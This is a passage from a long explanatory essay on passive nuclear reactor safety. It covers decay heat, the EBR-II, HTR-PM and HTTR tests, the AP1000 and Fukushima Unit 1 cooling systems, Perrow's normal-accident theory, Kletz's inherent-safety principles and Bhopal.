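If a safety system needs no operator, signal or power, analysts do not have to estimate how often those will fail. Some reactors come close to this with passive systems, which have to stop the chain reaction and then carry heat away from the fuel for days. Removing the heat is usually the harder task.

### Heat after shutdown

When a uranium atom splits, it leaves fragments, many of them radioactive. They go on decaying after the chain reaction stops, and control rods cannot slow them down. Engineers often estimate this decay heat with the formula

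P = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)],

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, T is how long the reactor ran at that power and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. The table applies it to a core that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year. The last column gives the amount of water, already at its boiling point, that the heat would turn to steam at atmospheric pressure.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled away |
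|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 MW | 310 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 51 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 22 tonnes an hour |

Detailed calculations can differ from this formula by a fifth or more, but it shows why a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Three Mile Island the chain reaction stopped within eight seconds, but decay heat did most of the damage to the fuel over the next few hours.

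### Grades of passivity

The IAEA's 1991 paper on safety terms divides passive systems into four categories, according to what they need in order to work.

| Category | What the system needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No signal, outside power, moving parts or moving fluid | A metal tube around the fuel; heat leaving a core by conduction and radiation |
| B | A moving fluid | Water circulating by natural convection through a cooler that is always open |
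| C | Moving parts, with or without a moving fluid | A spring-loaded relief valve; a check valve, which lets water flow one way only |
| D | A signal and stored energy to start it | A battery opens a valve and water runs down from a tank |

Control rods that fall into the core by gravity after a trip signal belong to category D. Most passive cooling systems in large water-cooled reactors do too, so they still depend on sensors, logic and valves for the first few seconds. The categories do not rank reliability. A well-tested valve may be more reliable than a natural flow that nobody has measured under accident conditions.

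### The EBR-II tests

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small reactor in Idaho that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. Its core, pumps and heat exchanger sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. On 3 April 1986, the staff twice cut off normal cooling while the reactor was at or near full power, and kept the control rods from dropping.

The reactor shut itself down because its fuel, sodium and steel expanded as they got hotter, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002). The nuclei that could split were then further apart, and more neutrons escaped from the core. As a result, each fission caused slightly less than one further fission on average, and the power fell.

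A second effect works against this. Fuel cools as the power falls, and cooler fuel makes the chain reaction easier to sustain. Sackett (1997) reports in *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* that this effect was weak in EBR-II because metal fuel conducts heat well and so was not much hotter than the surrounding sodium.

In the first test, the staff cut the power to the main pumps, which took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. The core was still producing a lot of heat while the flow fell, so its temperature rose sharply, peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped as the reactor's power fell. Before the test, engineers had predicted that the metal around the hottest fuel could reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainty, which is below sodium's boiling point of about 900°C. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden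 and colleagues, 1987) reports that the sodium temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with the predictions. Argonne National Laboratory's *ETTD*, a database of the tests, records no sign of fuel failure.

In the second test, the main pumps kept running but the staff stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat out of the pool. The sodium entering the core therefore got steadily warmer. Engineers measure how far a chain reaction is from balance in units called dollars. Reducing EBR-II from full power to zero cooled its fuel and added 0.30 dollars, while each extra degree at the inlet removed about 0.0072. The two effects balanced after a rise of

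0.30 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 42°C,

which is about how much the inlet had warmed when the power reached zero. The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value. In both tests, according to Argonne, temperatures settled near their normal operating levels within ten minutes.

The first test depended on new pump controllers. Planchon and colleagues write that it would have been impossible with the reactor's original ones. The new controllers kept each pump connected to its spinning motor-generator, whose stored energy made the pump slow down more gradually. In another full-power test, the controllers stretched the slowdown to 300 seconds, and the predicted peak temperature fell to 672°C even with a small auxiliary pump turned off. That auxiliary pump ran on a battery during the test of 3 April. If the main pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed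 an automatic shutdown to stay within its temperature limits, so the staff installed a special over-temperature trip for the test.

The staff also disconnected the motors that could pull control rods out of the core, because a withdrawn rod could easily have outweighed the effect of expansion. The tests provide no evidence about an accidental rod withdrawal, a sodium leak or a sodium fire. A 3,000-megawatt reactor is also 48 times as powerful as the one tested. Planchon and colleagues calculated that larger reactors with metal fuel would respond similarly, but expected a much less favourable response from oxide fuel, which most power reactors use. Oxide conducts heat poorly and runs hotter, so it cools more as the power falls, and this cooling does more to keep the chain reaction going.

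The published accounts disagree about how much protection stayed in place during the second test. Sackett writes that the staff bypassed the reactor's trips, while Planchon and colleagues list the normal trips among the protections that remained. Planchon and colleagues are probably right, because they ran the test and wrote their account a year later.

### The HTR-PM tests

The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in China has two reactors filled with fuel balls the size of billiard balls. Helium gas carries their heat to steam generators. Tsinghua University's *Chinese HTR-PM Demo begins commercial operation* dates the plant's loss-of-cooling tests to 13 August and 1 September 2023, one on each reactor. (Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, gives 23 August for the first.)

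Each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat when the staff cut the power to the helium blowers and the feedwater pumps. They also isolated the steam generators so heat could not leave through them. The control rods dropped, and decay heat passed through the fuel balls and the surrounding graphite to the wall of the reactor vessel, and from there to a cooling system outside. By the formula above, decay heat was about 2 megawatts per reactor after an hour and 0.9 after a day. NucNet describes a two-day cooling test, and New Atlas reports that temperatures settled after about 35 hours.

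The design makes this possible by spreading the heat out. Each cubic metre of the core produces about 3.2 megawatts, a thirtieth of the figure for an ordinary pressurised-water reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. The fuel also tolerates temperatures up to about 1,620°C. The researchers measured temperatures in the reactor's structures, according to Tsinghua's announcement, but the announcement gives no peak fuel temperature.

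This method of cooling limits the size of the reactor. Doubling the radius of a cylindrical core without changing its height quadruples the fuel it holds but only doubles the area of the side wall through which it loses heat. Dong writes that designers therefore usually limit such reactors to about 200 megawatts and build several for a bigger plant. The tests were thus close to commercial scale for this type of reactor, though 20 per cent below the 250 megawatts for which each unit was designed.

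Tsinghua calls the HTR-PM an "inherently safe reactor". GRS, a German nuclear safety institute, objects to the term in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*. It accepts that the tests demonstrated passive removal of decay heat, but says other accidents could still happen. The steam side of the plant is at higher pressure than the helium, so a broken tube could let water into the core. The water would strengthen the chain reaction and corrode the graphite, and it could force open the safety valves. A large inflow of air could also damage the core, although GRS considers this unlikely because it would take two leaks at once. The tests did not include a loss of helium pressure, but GRS says that simple calculations show passive cooling would be enough in that case.

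The tests also did not show that the reactor could stop its chain reaction without control rods, since the rods went in. That evidence comes from a smaller Japanese reactor, the HTTR. In a test described in *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), staff stopped all the helium circulators while the reactor was at its full power of 30 megawatts and left the rods where they were. The power fell quickly as the core heated up. The chain reaction later restarted by itself and settled at about 1.2 per cent of full power, or 0.36 megawatts. The reactor was stable but not fully shut down, and water-cooled panels around its vessel were still removing heat. According to JAEA, the Japanese agency that runs the reactor, the fuel stayed below its limit of 1,600°C.

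The HTTR's staff had also tested a mild version of the accident that EBR-II's staff ruled out. At 24 megawatts, they pulled the central pair of control rods out by up to 40 millimetres. The power jumped, then fell and settled somewhat above its original level.

### How the AP1000 cools its core

Westinghouse's AP1000 is a water-cooled reactor that produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat. That is far more than its vessel wall can lose by itself, so the reactor has to bring cool water to the fuel.

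If the reactor's pipework is intact but normal cooling fails, hot water rises from the reactor to a heat exchanger in a large tank inside the containment building. The water cools there, becomes denser and sinks back to the reactor. Opening either of two valves on the return pipe starts this circulation. Compressed air holds the valves shut, so they open if the air or the electricity fails.

The water in the tank eventually boils. Its steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, and gutters return the water to the tank. Water from a second tank, on the roof, runs down the outside of the vessel while a natural draught of air carries heat away. The roof tank lasts about three days, after which somebody has to refill it or pump water from elsewhere.

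A leak is harder to handle because the reactor also needs new water. Ten metres of water exerts about one atmosphere of pressure, while the reactor normally runs at more than 150, so water cannot simply drain into it from a tank. The AP1000 therefore adds water in steps. Two tanks already at reactor pressure start to drain into the reactor, and two others use compressed nitrogen to inject water once the pressure has dropped far enough. Meanwhile, valves open in four stages to release the remaining pressure so the large tank can drain into the reactor by gravity. Later, water that has collected at the bottom of the containment flows back to the core through screens.

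The AP1000's pressure-release valves must not open automatically whenever power fails, because opening them by mistake would cause a large leak. Battery-powered motors open the first three stages of valves, and small explosive charges triggered by an electrical signal open the fourth. A protection system, also on batteries, signals the valves to open based on measured levels and pressures, and it has a separate backup. Check valves must then open under a very small difference in pressure. The AP1000 can go three days without pumps, diesel generators or operators, but it still needs working sensors, logic, batteries and valves.

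### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the passive cooling system of Unit 1, the oldest reactor, failed because of its valves. The system had two isolation condensers, each a set of tubes in a tank of water high in the reactor building. Steam from the reactor rose into the tubes, condensed and ran back down by gravity, while the water in the tank boiled off through vents to the outside. Each condenser had four valves in its pipes, three of them normally open, and opening the fourth started the cooling.

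The timeline for 11 March 2011 follows the official investigations.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | An earthquake strikes, the reactor shuts down and the plant loses outside power; diesel generators start |
| 14:52 | High reactor pressure starts both condensers automatically |
| 15:03 | Operators stop both condensers because the reactor is cooling very fast |
| 15:17 to 15:34 | Operators start and stop condenser A several times to control the pressure, and leave it off |
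| 15:37 to about 15:50 | Flooding from the tsunami cuts the generators' power and then the batteries' |
| About 16:45 | A worker sees faint steam at the vents |
| 18:18 | Some indicator lights come back and show closed valves; operators open them and see steam, but it soon stops |
| 18:25 | Operators close a valve again, fearing that the tank has run dry |
| 21:30 | Operators open it once more |

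The operators had good reason to stop the condensers at 15:03. Their procedures limited cooling to 55°C an hour to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress, and the condensers were exceeding this. They still had power and could restart the cooling whenever they wanted, but condenser A was off when the tsunami arrived.

The loss of battery power then caused a second problem. A broken condenser pipe could have released radioactive steam outside the containment, so the designers had added a circuit that closed all the valves if it detected a break. To make the circuit fail-safe, they designed it to close the valves if it lost power too. When the batteries flooded, the circuit signalled the valves to close, which cut off the cooling even though no pipe was known to have broken.

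The valves also needed power to move. Those inside the containment ran on alternating current and those outside ran on batteries. The two supplies failed at slightly different times, so some valves may have stopped partway. The government's Investigation Committee, which reported in 2011 and 2012, concluded that the condensers had lost almost all their function.

The water left in the tanks supports this. Unit 1 had produced 1,380 megawatts of heat, so by the formula its decay heat an hour after shutdown was about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away 24 tonnes of water an hour. Each tank held about 100 tonnes. When the plant's owner, TEPCO, inspected them that October, condenser A's tank was still about 65 per cent full and B's about 85, compared with a normal level of around 80. Several hours of effective cooling would have used much more water.

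The indicator lights were out, so the control-room crew did not know whether the condensers were running. Staff in the site's emergency centre, in another building, believed they were. Faint steam at the vents seemed to confirm this, but a tank that was already hot could have kept steaming for some time after the condensers stopped. At about 17:50, workers on their way to check the tank turned back because of high radiation, a sign that cooling had failed. No operator on the shift had used the condensers in a real event. The Investigation Committee found that the false belief that the condensers were running delayed efforts to pump in water and vent the containment, and that people at the site and at TEPCO's headquarters should have realised what a loss of power would do to the valves.

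Japan's parliament set up a separate commission, which reported in 2012 and was less critical of the operators. Several operators told the commission that they had stopped the condensers to check for a leak because the pressure was falling so fast. The commission found this explanation reasonable and rejected TEPCO's, which relied on the cooling limit. The investigations agree that the crew lacked the training and instructions for such a blackout.

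Leaving the condensers on at 15:34 might not have saved the reactor, since the signals to close their valves would have come anyway. But a valve without power stays where it is, so some cooling might have continued if the valves had stopped partly open. A crew that knew the condensers were off would at least have had a reason to look for another source of water sooner.

### Weak forces, trapped gas and blocked strainers

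A passive system can also fail with all its valves open. Natural circulation is driven by the difference in weight between a column of cold water and a column of hot water. If their densities are 950 and 700 kilograms per cubic metre and both columns are 5 metres tall, the driving pressure is

(950 − 700) × 9.81 × 5 ≈ 12,000 pascals,

or about an eighth of an atmosphere. A reactor's main pumps supply several atmospheres. Extra friction that a pump would barely notice can therefore slow natural circulation a lot. The force also weakens as the cooler's tank heats up, because the returning water is then less dense.

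Gas can stop the flow. In the example above, a pocket of gas 1.3 metres tall in the cold column would replace enough water to cancel the driving pressure. Gas that does not condense can also collect in a condenser's tubes and keep steam away from the cold metal. This is more likely once fuel overheats, because the metal tubes that hold the fuel react with steam to produce hydrogen. A condenser that starts late may therefore work less well than one that starts on time. Designers put vents and gas detectors at high points, but cooling can then depend on those devices working.

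After a pipe breaks, escaping steam can strip insulation off nearby pipes, and water can then carry the debris to the cooling system's strainers. At the Barsebäck plant in Sweden in July 1992, steam from a relief valve that had opened by mistake tore off mineral wool, which clogged strainers in the emergency cooling water within about an hour. The operators cleared them by reversing the flow. Barsebäck used pumps, which can pull water through a partly blocked strainer for a while. A passive system that relies on the pressure of a metre or two of water has much less force to spare, so the AP1000's designers limited the amount of fibrous insulation near its pipes.

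### Estimating the reliability of a passive system

An analyst has to estimate how often the valves fail to open and how often the natural flow is too weak when they do. The first estimate uses the same methods as for any other equipment. Mamenta (2026), in *Comparative Reliability Analysis of Passive and Active Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, applied them to the NuScale reactor, a small American design whose emergency cooling starts when vent valves open at the top of the reactor vessel.

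Mamenta modelled two sets of vent valves, each failing 1.4 times in 1,000 demands, and used the beta-factor model to assume that a tenth of these failures have a shared cause. The estimated probability that both sets fail is 1.42 in 10,000, and the shared cause accounts for 98.9 per cent of it. For the emergency condensers of another small reactor, the BWRX-300, the estimated probability of failure was 2.10 in 10,000. Mamenta classes the condensers as active because they need control signals and battery power to start, although they then work passively.

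The comparison is too sensitive to its assumptions to favour either design. Mamenta assumed that shared causes produced 15 per cent of failures in the BWRX-300's components but 10 per cent in NuScale's valves. Using 15 per cent for both would raise NuScale's result to about 2.1 in 10,000 and remove the difference. These percentages are general industry estimates, not measurements of either design.

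The strength of the natural flow is harder to estimate, because a flow can weaken gradually, without a distinct failure that engineers can count. Since the early 2000s, researchers have mostly estimated it by simulation. They list everything that could weaken the flow, such as friction, trapped gas or a warm tank, and assign each a range of likely values. A computer then draws one value for each, calculates the cooling and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the fuel gets too hot is the estimated failure probability.

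The answer can depend heavily on the assumed ranges. Suppose a cooler has to remove 10 megawatts and the simulation predicts an average of 13. If the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 megawatts, the cooler falls short about 2.3 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 1 megawatt, it falls short about 0.13 per cent of the time, or 17 times less often. Analysts often have to choose between such values by judgement. More runs make the calculation more precise, but they cannot correct a model that leaves out an important effect. Full-scale tests like those at EBR-II and Shidao Bay are valuable for this reason, although each covers only a few conditions.

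### Boron in the NuScale reactor

The NuScale design cools the reactor by boiling and condensing water, and reviewers found that this could cause problems after the emergency was over. Once the vent valves open, steam flows from the reactor into a surrounding steel vessel, condenses on its cool wall and returns to the reactor through a second set of valves. The steel vessel stands in a large pool, which absorbs the heat.

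The reactor's water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. Most of the boron stays behind when the water boils. For example, 50 tonnes of water with 1,000 parts per million of boron contain 50 kilograms of it. If 10 tonnes boil off and condense elsewhere, the remaining 40 tonnes have 1,250 parts per million and the condensed water has almost none. The core is safer than before while the two stay apart, but the condensed water could restart the chain reaction if it entered the core quickly.

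The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who advise the NRC, raised this problem in March 2020. NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix with the returning water. In June the committee noted that operators could still push the diluted water into the core while trying to recover from an accident. Adding water when a reactor's water level is low is normally sensible, and at Three Mile Island it would have saved the fuel. In this case, adding water could conceivably have caused a new accident in a reactor that was already cool and stable.

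The NRC approved the design in 2020 and deferred the recovery procedures until a utility applied to build a plant. This was defensible, because the passive cooling needed no operator action and would give operators days to plan the recovery. But they would have to know that the boron was unevenly distributed, and a sample from one place might not show the concentration elsewhere. For its larger version, which the NRC approved in May 2025, NuScale added baskets of boron oxide inside the steel vessel. Condensed steam dissolves the boron oxide on its way back to the core, so the returning water already contains boron and operators have less need to know where the diluted water is.

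## Simpler designs and safety equipment that causes accidents

NuScale dealt with its boron problem by adding equipment, as engineers often do when they find a new hazard. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who blamed Three Mile Island mostly on the plant's complexity, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this habit can backfire, because each safeguard makes a plant more complicated and gives it new ways to fail.

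### Perrow's two properties

Perrow's first property is interactive complexity, which is high when parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of production, in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. At Three Mile Island, for example, water that had leaked into the compressed-air system probably stopped the feedwater pumps. On an assembly line, in contrast, a fault at one station mostly affects the next one, where it is easy to see.

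The second property is tight coupling. There is little slack between parts, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complicated but loosely coupled, because a department can cancel a class if the lecturer falls ill. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both properties and expected them to have "system accidents", in which several failures combine in a way the designers did not foresee.

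Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex plant need freedom to investigate, since no rule book covers every surprise. In a tightly coupled plant, they need to follow rehearsed responses set by management, because there is no time to improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could provide both.

He thinks extra safety devices can make a system less safe. A new valve or sensor brings its own wiring, power supply and false alarms, any of which may disturb equipment that worked well before. People may also take more risks because they trust the device, much as the supervisors at Buncefield waited for an alarm before acting.

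The 1986 Chernobyl explosion happened during a test of a safety measure meant to keep cooling pumps running on the energy of a slowing turbine. The emergency shutdown probably contributed to the accident. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. As the rods went in, the graphite first pushed neutron-absorbing water out of the bottom of the core, which raised the power there. But *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* (Meshkati, 1991) reports that the staff had also deliberately disconnected six important safety devices that night, so the accident gives little reason to have fewer of them.

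Perrow claimed that a complex, tightly coupled technology will eventually have a system accident, however well people run it. He did not claim that such accidents are frequent. His claim is a weak prediction on its own, because anything with a constant accident rate above zero, including the fuel tank, will eventually have an accident. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, makes a stronger claim, that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever safety measures people take. If that is right, adding protection to such a plant should not lower its accident rate. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

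### The loose plates at Fermi 1

One of Perrow's examples is Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan with a full thermal power of 200 megawatts. In 1956 the government's safety advisers worried that melted fuel might collect below the core and restart the chain reaction. The builders responded in 1959 by adding six zirconium plates to split up any falling fuel, according to Flanagan's *Overview of Past U.S. SFR Operations Experience* (2019).

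By August 1966, the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 40 to 47 per cent hotter than the rest, Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved four assemblies to see whether the high readings moved with them. Flanagan writes that the hot spots changed place at each start-up but did not follow the assemblies. That pattern fits a loose object drifting below the core, not a bad thermometer or a bad assembly.

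On 5 October the operators were raising the power and had reached about 34 megawatts when radiation alarms sounded. Two assemblies had partly melted. Two of the six plates had come off their screws, and the flowing sodium had pressed at least one against the fuel inlets.

Engineers placed the first plate they recovered under a model of the core's base to test it. It blocked 92 per cent of the flow to one inlet but only 30 per cent to its neighbour, while their calculations required about 95 per cent at both. They did not discover that the second plate was loose until they drained the sodium two years later. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, considered the second plate the more likely cause because it was flatter, though nobody knew when it had come loose.

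The reactor returned to full power four years after the accident and closed in 1972, according to *LMFBR Operational and Experimental In-Core Local-Fault Experience, Primarily with Oxide Fuel Elements* (Warinner, 1980). The owners did not replace the plates. According to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), they had decided that a complete loss of coolant flow, the accident the plates were designed for, was impossible.

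They did add guards at the fuel inlets, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) called an improvement in safety. Later reactors of this type have several openings for each assembly, so one object cannot cover them all. The accident therefore shows the danger of one badly considered addition more than the danger of additions in general.

A designer can compare how often a device would prevent an accident with how often it would cause one. Suppose that the whole core would melt once in 100,000 years and that the plates would prevent the worst outcome nine times in ten, or 0.000009 severe accidents a year. If a plate came loose and blocked the coolant once in 1,000 years, the plates would cause 0.001 smaller accidents a year, about 110 times as many as the severe accidents they prevented. They would be worth having only if a severe accident did more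 than about 110 times as much harm as a small one, which is quite possible for a reactor. But the designers could not have known whether the plates were worth having without asking what a loose plate would do. Lochbaum thinks that asking this question could have prevented the accident.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents. On the aircraft carriers they visited, officers ran routine work through a strict hierarchy. When aircraft were landing, authority passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing. An organisation could apparently be centralised at one moment and decentralised at the next, contrary to Perrow's claim that it cannot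 be both. The researchers also credited the good safety records to clear agreement on safety, learning from near misses, and redundancy, the remedy that Perrow distrusted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the organisations in these studies were not complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers were at peace and could delay or divert a landing. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of the work, which is unusual. By contrast, before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline on the space station.

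Dulac and colleagues also find Roberts's definition of a highly reliable organisation too generous. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A factory that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it could have an accident every day and still qualify.

Their objection to the carrier studies is persuasive, but it exposes a weakness in Perrow's theory too. When a dangerous system has a good safety record, a defender of the theory can decide that the system must be loosely coupled after all, or say, even after thirty years of safe operation, that the accident is still to come. Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement and gave no scale that would lead two analysts to the same answer.

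In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins criticised the theory's vague definitions and added that it covers very few accidents. Even Fermi 1 is hard to classify. It was a system accident if that means one the designers did not foresee, but an ordinary equipment failure if a system accident must also be one that a competent review would have missed. To test the theory fairly, analysts would need to score plants on a fixed scale before seeing the accident records.

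The two properties are still useful as design advice. Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, although many others make a plant simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary links between systems or leave more slack. They can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, just as lifeboats help passengers whatever sinks the ship.

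Safety equipment can have side effects, though. Lochbaum compares Fermi 1 with the Eastland, a passenger steamer that was already unstable when it took on extra lifeboats after the Titanic disaster. It rolled over beside its dock in Chicago in 1915, and 844 people died.

### Kletz's principles

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, developed this kind of advice into a method. His article *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978) came a few years after an explosion at Flixborough in England, where tens of tonnes of hot cyclohexane escaped and 28 people died. He wanted designers to remove or reduce a hazard before adding protection against it, and his main principles were:

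- **Use less.** Keep so little of the dangerous material that losing all of it would do limited harm.
- **Substitute.** Use a safer material or a different reaction.
- **Moderate.** Keep the material in a milder condition, such as cold or diluted, so that a leak spreads less.
- **Simplify.** Design out opportunities for error, and equipment that the process does not need. A vessel strong enough for the highest pressure its pump can produce needs no relief valve against that pump.

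Suppose a factory uses 200 kilograms of a toxic liquid an hour and keeps 40 tonnes in a tank, enough for just over eight days. It could instead make the liquid as needed and send it straight to the next unit through a pipe 50 metres long and 5 centimetres across. The pipe holds about 0.1 cubic metres, or 100 kilograms if the liquid is as dense as water. If the pipe breaks and the staff take half an hour to stop production, another 100 kilograms escape. The largest release from the pipe is therefore 200 kilograms, compared with 40,000 from the tank.

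The dangerous area shrinks by less than this factor of 200. The volume of air that a gas can poison is roughly proportional to the mass of the gas. If the cloud spreads as a half-sphere, its radius is proportional to the cube root of its volume, so the radius shrinks by a factor of about six and the area on the ground by a factor of about 34. This is still a very large gain if people live near the factory.

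But the tank also let the second unit run for eight days after the first one broke down. With only the pipe, a breakdown in the first unit stops the second almost at once, and starting and stopping a chemical unit is often riskier than running it steadily. In Perrow's terms, using less has made the factory more tightly coupled. For a very toxic liquid, doing without the tank is probably still better, because most stoppages cost only money.

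### Bhopal

Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, several hundred kilograms of water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of MIC. The resulting reaction heated the tank until its safety valve opened, and tens of tonnes of gas escaped over the city. Meshkati gives a toll of about 3,800 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries, but later estimates of the deaths are much higher.

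The plant had several protections, but almost none of them worked:

| Protection | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration of the tank | Managers had shut it down months earlier |
| High-temperature alarm | Its setting was below the temperature at which the plant now stored the MIC |
| Pressure gauge | It rose from 3 to 10 pounds per square inch two hours before the main leak, but operators were used to faulty gauges and distrusted it |
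| Spare tank | It was meant to be empty, but its gauge showed it 22 per cent full |
| Scrubber, which neutralises gas with caustic soda | Operators started it too late, and a meter did not show whether the soda was flowing |
| Flare, which burns gas off | A piece of its pipe was missing |

The operators first detected the leak when their eyes began to water. Many had no oxygen masks and had to run when the gas reached the control room.

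Repairing all this equipment would have helped, but probably not enough. The designers had sized the scrubber and the flare for much smaller flows than the overheated tank produced, and the plant's water sprays could not reach the top of the stack, where the gas came out.

Kletz therefore put more weight on the 40 tonnes of stored MIC. MIC was an intermediate that the plant stored for convenience but could have fed straight into the next reaction. The plant could also have avoided MIC by combining the same raw materials in a different order, although one of them, phosgene, is itself very toxic. Keeping the tank near 0°C would have slowed the reaction at the start and given the operators more time.

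Investigators disagree about how the water got in. India's government scientists and many of the plant's workers traced it to pipe-washing that evening. Nobody had inserted a metal disc to seal off the section being washed. On this account, water leaked past closed valves and reached the tank through a "jumper" pipe between two vent lines. The plant had added the jumper months earlier so that one line could be used while the other was being repaired. If so, the jumper was the kind of backup Perrow warned about, because it opened an unplanned path.

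Union Carbide blamed sabotage. Ashok Kalelkar, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, argued in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose directly to the tank. Water from the washing would have had to rise about three metres while drains were open at the washing point, and investigators later found part of the connecting pipework dry. But Union Carbide had hired the consultancy and had a strong interest in the conclusion, and Kalelkar did not publicly name the worker. In 2010 an Indian court convicted former managers of causing death by negligence, but nobody has been tried for sabotage.

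Kalelkar's physical argument is somewhat persuasive, but the evidence against any particular person is weak. The right remedy depends partly on which explanation is correct, because a metal disc would have stopped the washing water but not a saboteur with a hose. A much smaller stock of MIC would have limited the harm in either case.

Perrow did not count Bhopal as a system accident because he thought ordinary neglect caused it. His theory therefore does not explain one of the worst industrial accidents in history, but Kletz's first principle applies to it directly.

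### Three meanings of "simple"

A design may be simpler because it has fewer parts, because its parts affect each other in fewer ways, or because it is easier to operate. Improving one of these can make another worse.

| Change | Parts | Interactions | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fuel tank's separate trip | Fewer | Fewer | Harder, because the operator is now the last protection |
| Use one gauge for both control and alarm | Fewer | More, because one fault disables both | Easier until the gauge sticks |
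| Add MCAS to the 737 MAX | More | More, because one vane can now move the tail | Easier in normal flight, much harder if the vane fails |
| Replace the 40-tonne store with a pipe | Fewer | Fewer, but with less slack | Harder, because a fault in one unit soon stops both |

Removing the trip eliminates a sensor, some wiring and a valve, all of which need testing. But it raises the overflow frequency in the original tank calculation from 0.0001 a year to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or from once in 10,000 years to once in 100. The tank would be safer without the trip only if the trip caused about one equally serious accident a century, perhaps because its valve slammed shut and burst the pipeline.

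Kletz's strong vessel also does without a safety device, but it doesn't need a relief valve to protect it from the pump because its walls can withstand the pump's pressure. The fuel tank still needs its trip because the controller and the operator can still fail. A fire can raise the pressure higher than the pump can, so even the strong vessel might need a relief valve. Before removing a safety device, a designer has to check every hazard it protects against, including any that the original designers never wrote down.

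## Whether passive and simpler designs have fewer accidents

Calculated accident rates for reactors with passive cooling are very low, but the operating record is far too short to confirm them. Older reactors with pumps have had fewer accidents than their reputation suggests, but more than their calculated risk would imply. Aircraft and chemical plants supply more data, but neither industry's record isolates the effect of simpler design.

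### Westinghouse's figures for the AP1000

Westinghouse's own risk assessment of the AP1000, filed with the NRC in the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, gives a core damage frequency of 2.41 in 10 million per year, or one accident in about four million reactor-years. Westinghouse puts this at about a hundredth of the usual figure for operating pressurised-water reactors. The calculation covers faults that start inside the plant while it is running, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. It leaves out fires, floods, earthquakes and periods when the reactor is shut down.

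The analysts combined 26 kinds of starting fault with later failures, which gave 791 accident sequences. They then varied some of their assumptions to see how much the result changed.

| Changed assumption | Core damage per million reactor-years | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.241 | 1 |
| Operators never make an error | Slightly lower | Just under 1 |
| Check valves fail ten times as often | 0.88 | 3.7 times |
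| Five standby systems, including the diesel generators, never work | 7.4 | 31 times |
| Operators take none of the 30 actions in the model, and their indications fail too | 14 | 58 times |

The last row is equivalent to one accident in 71,000 reactor-years. This is an impressive result because it assumes that operators do nothing, while the existing plants Westinghouse compares it with rely on operator action. But operators still reduce the calculated risk 58-fold. Perfect operators would hardly reduce it further because the original figure already assumes that they usually succeed.

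Both tests of the operators consider only actions they fail to take. Operators can also switch off working equipment, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, so "operators never act" is not the worst case.

Common-cause failures account for nearly all the equipment-failure risk left in the model because, as with the identical trips at the fuel tank, redundancy has removed almost all the risk from random breakdowns. In the AP1000, these failures include explosive valves that do not fire, check valves that stick, clogged screens, and faults in the protection system's software.

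A single failure can still matter if an accident has already disabled the backups. The worst starting fault in the model is a break in one of the two lines that carry emergency water to the reactor. It contributes about a third of the total risk, because half the supply spills out of the break and the core depends on the other line. A plugged strainer on that other line can then stop the flow. If strainers there never plugged, the core damage frequency would fall by about a fifth.

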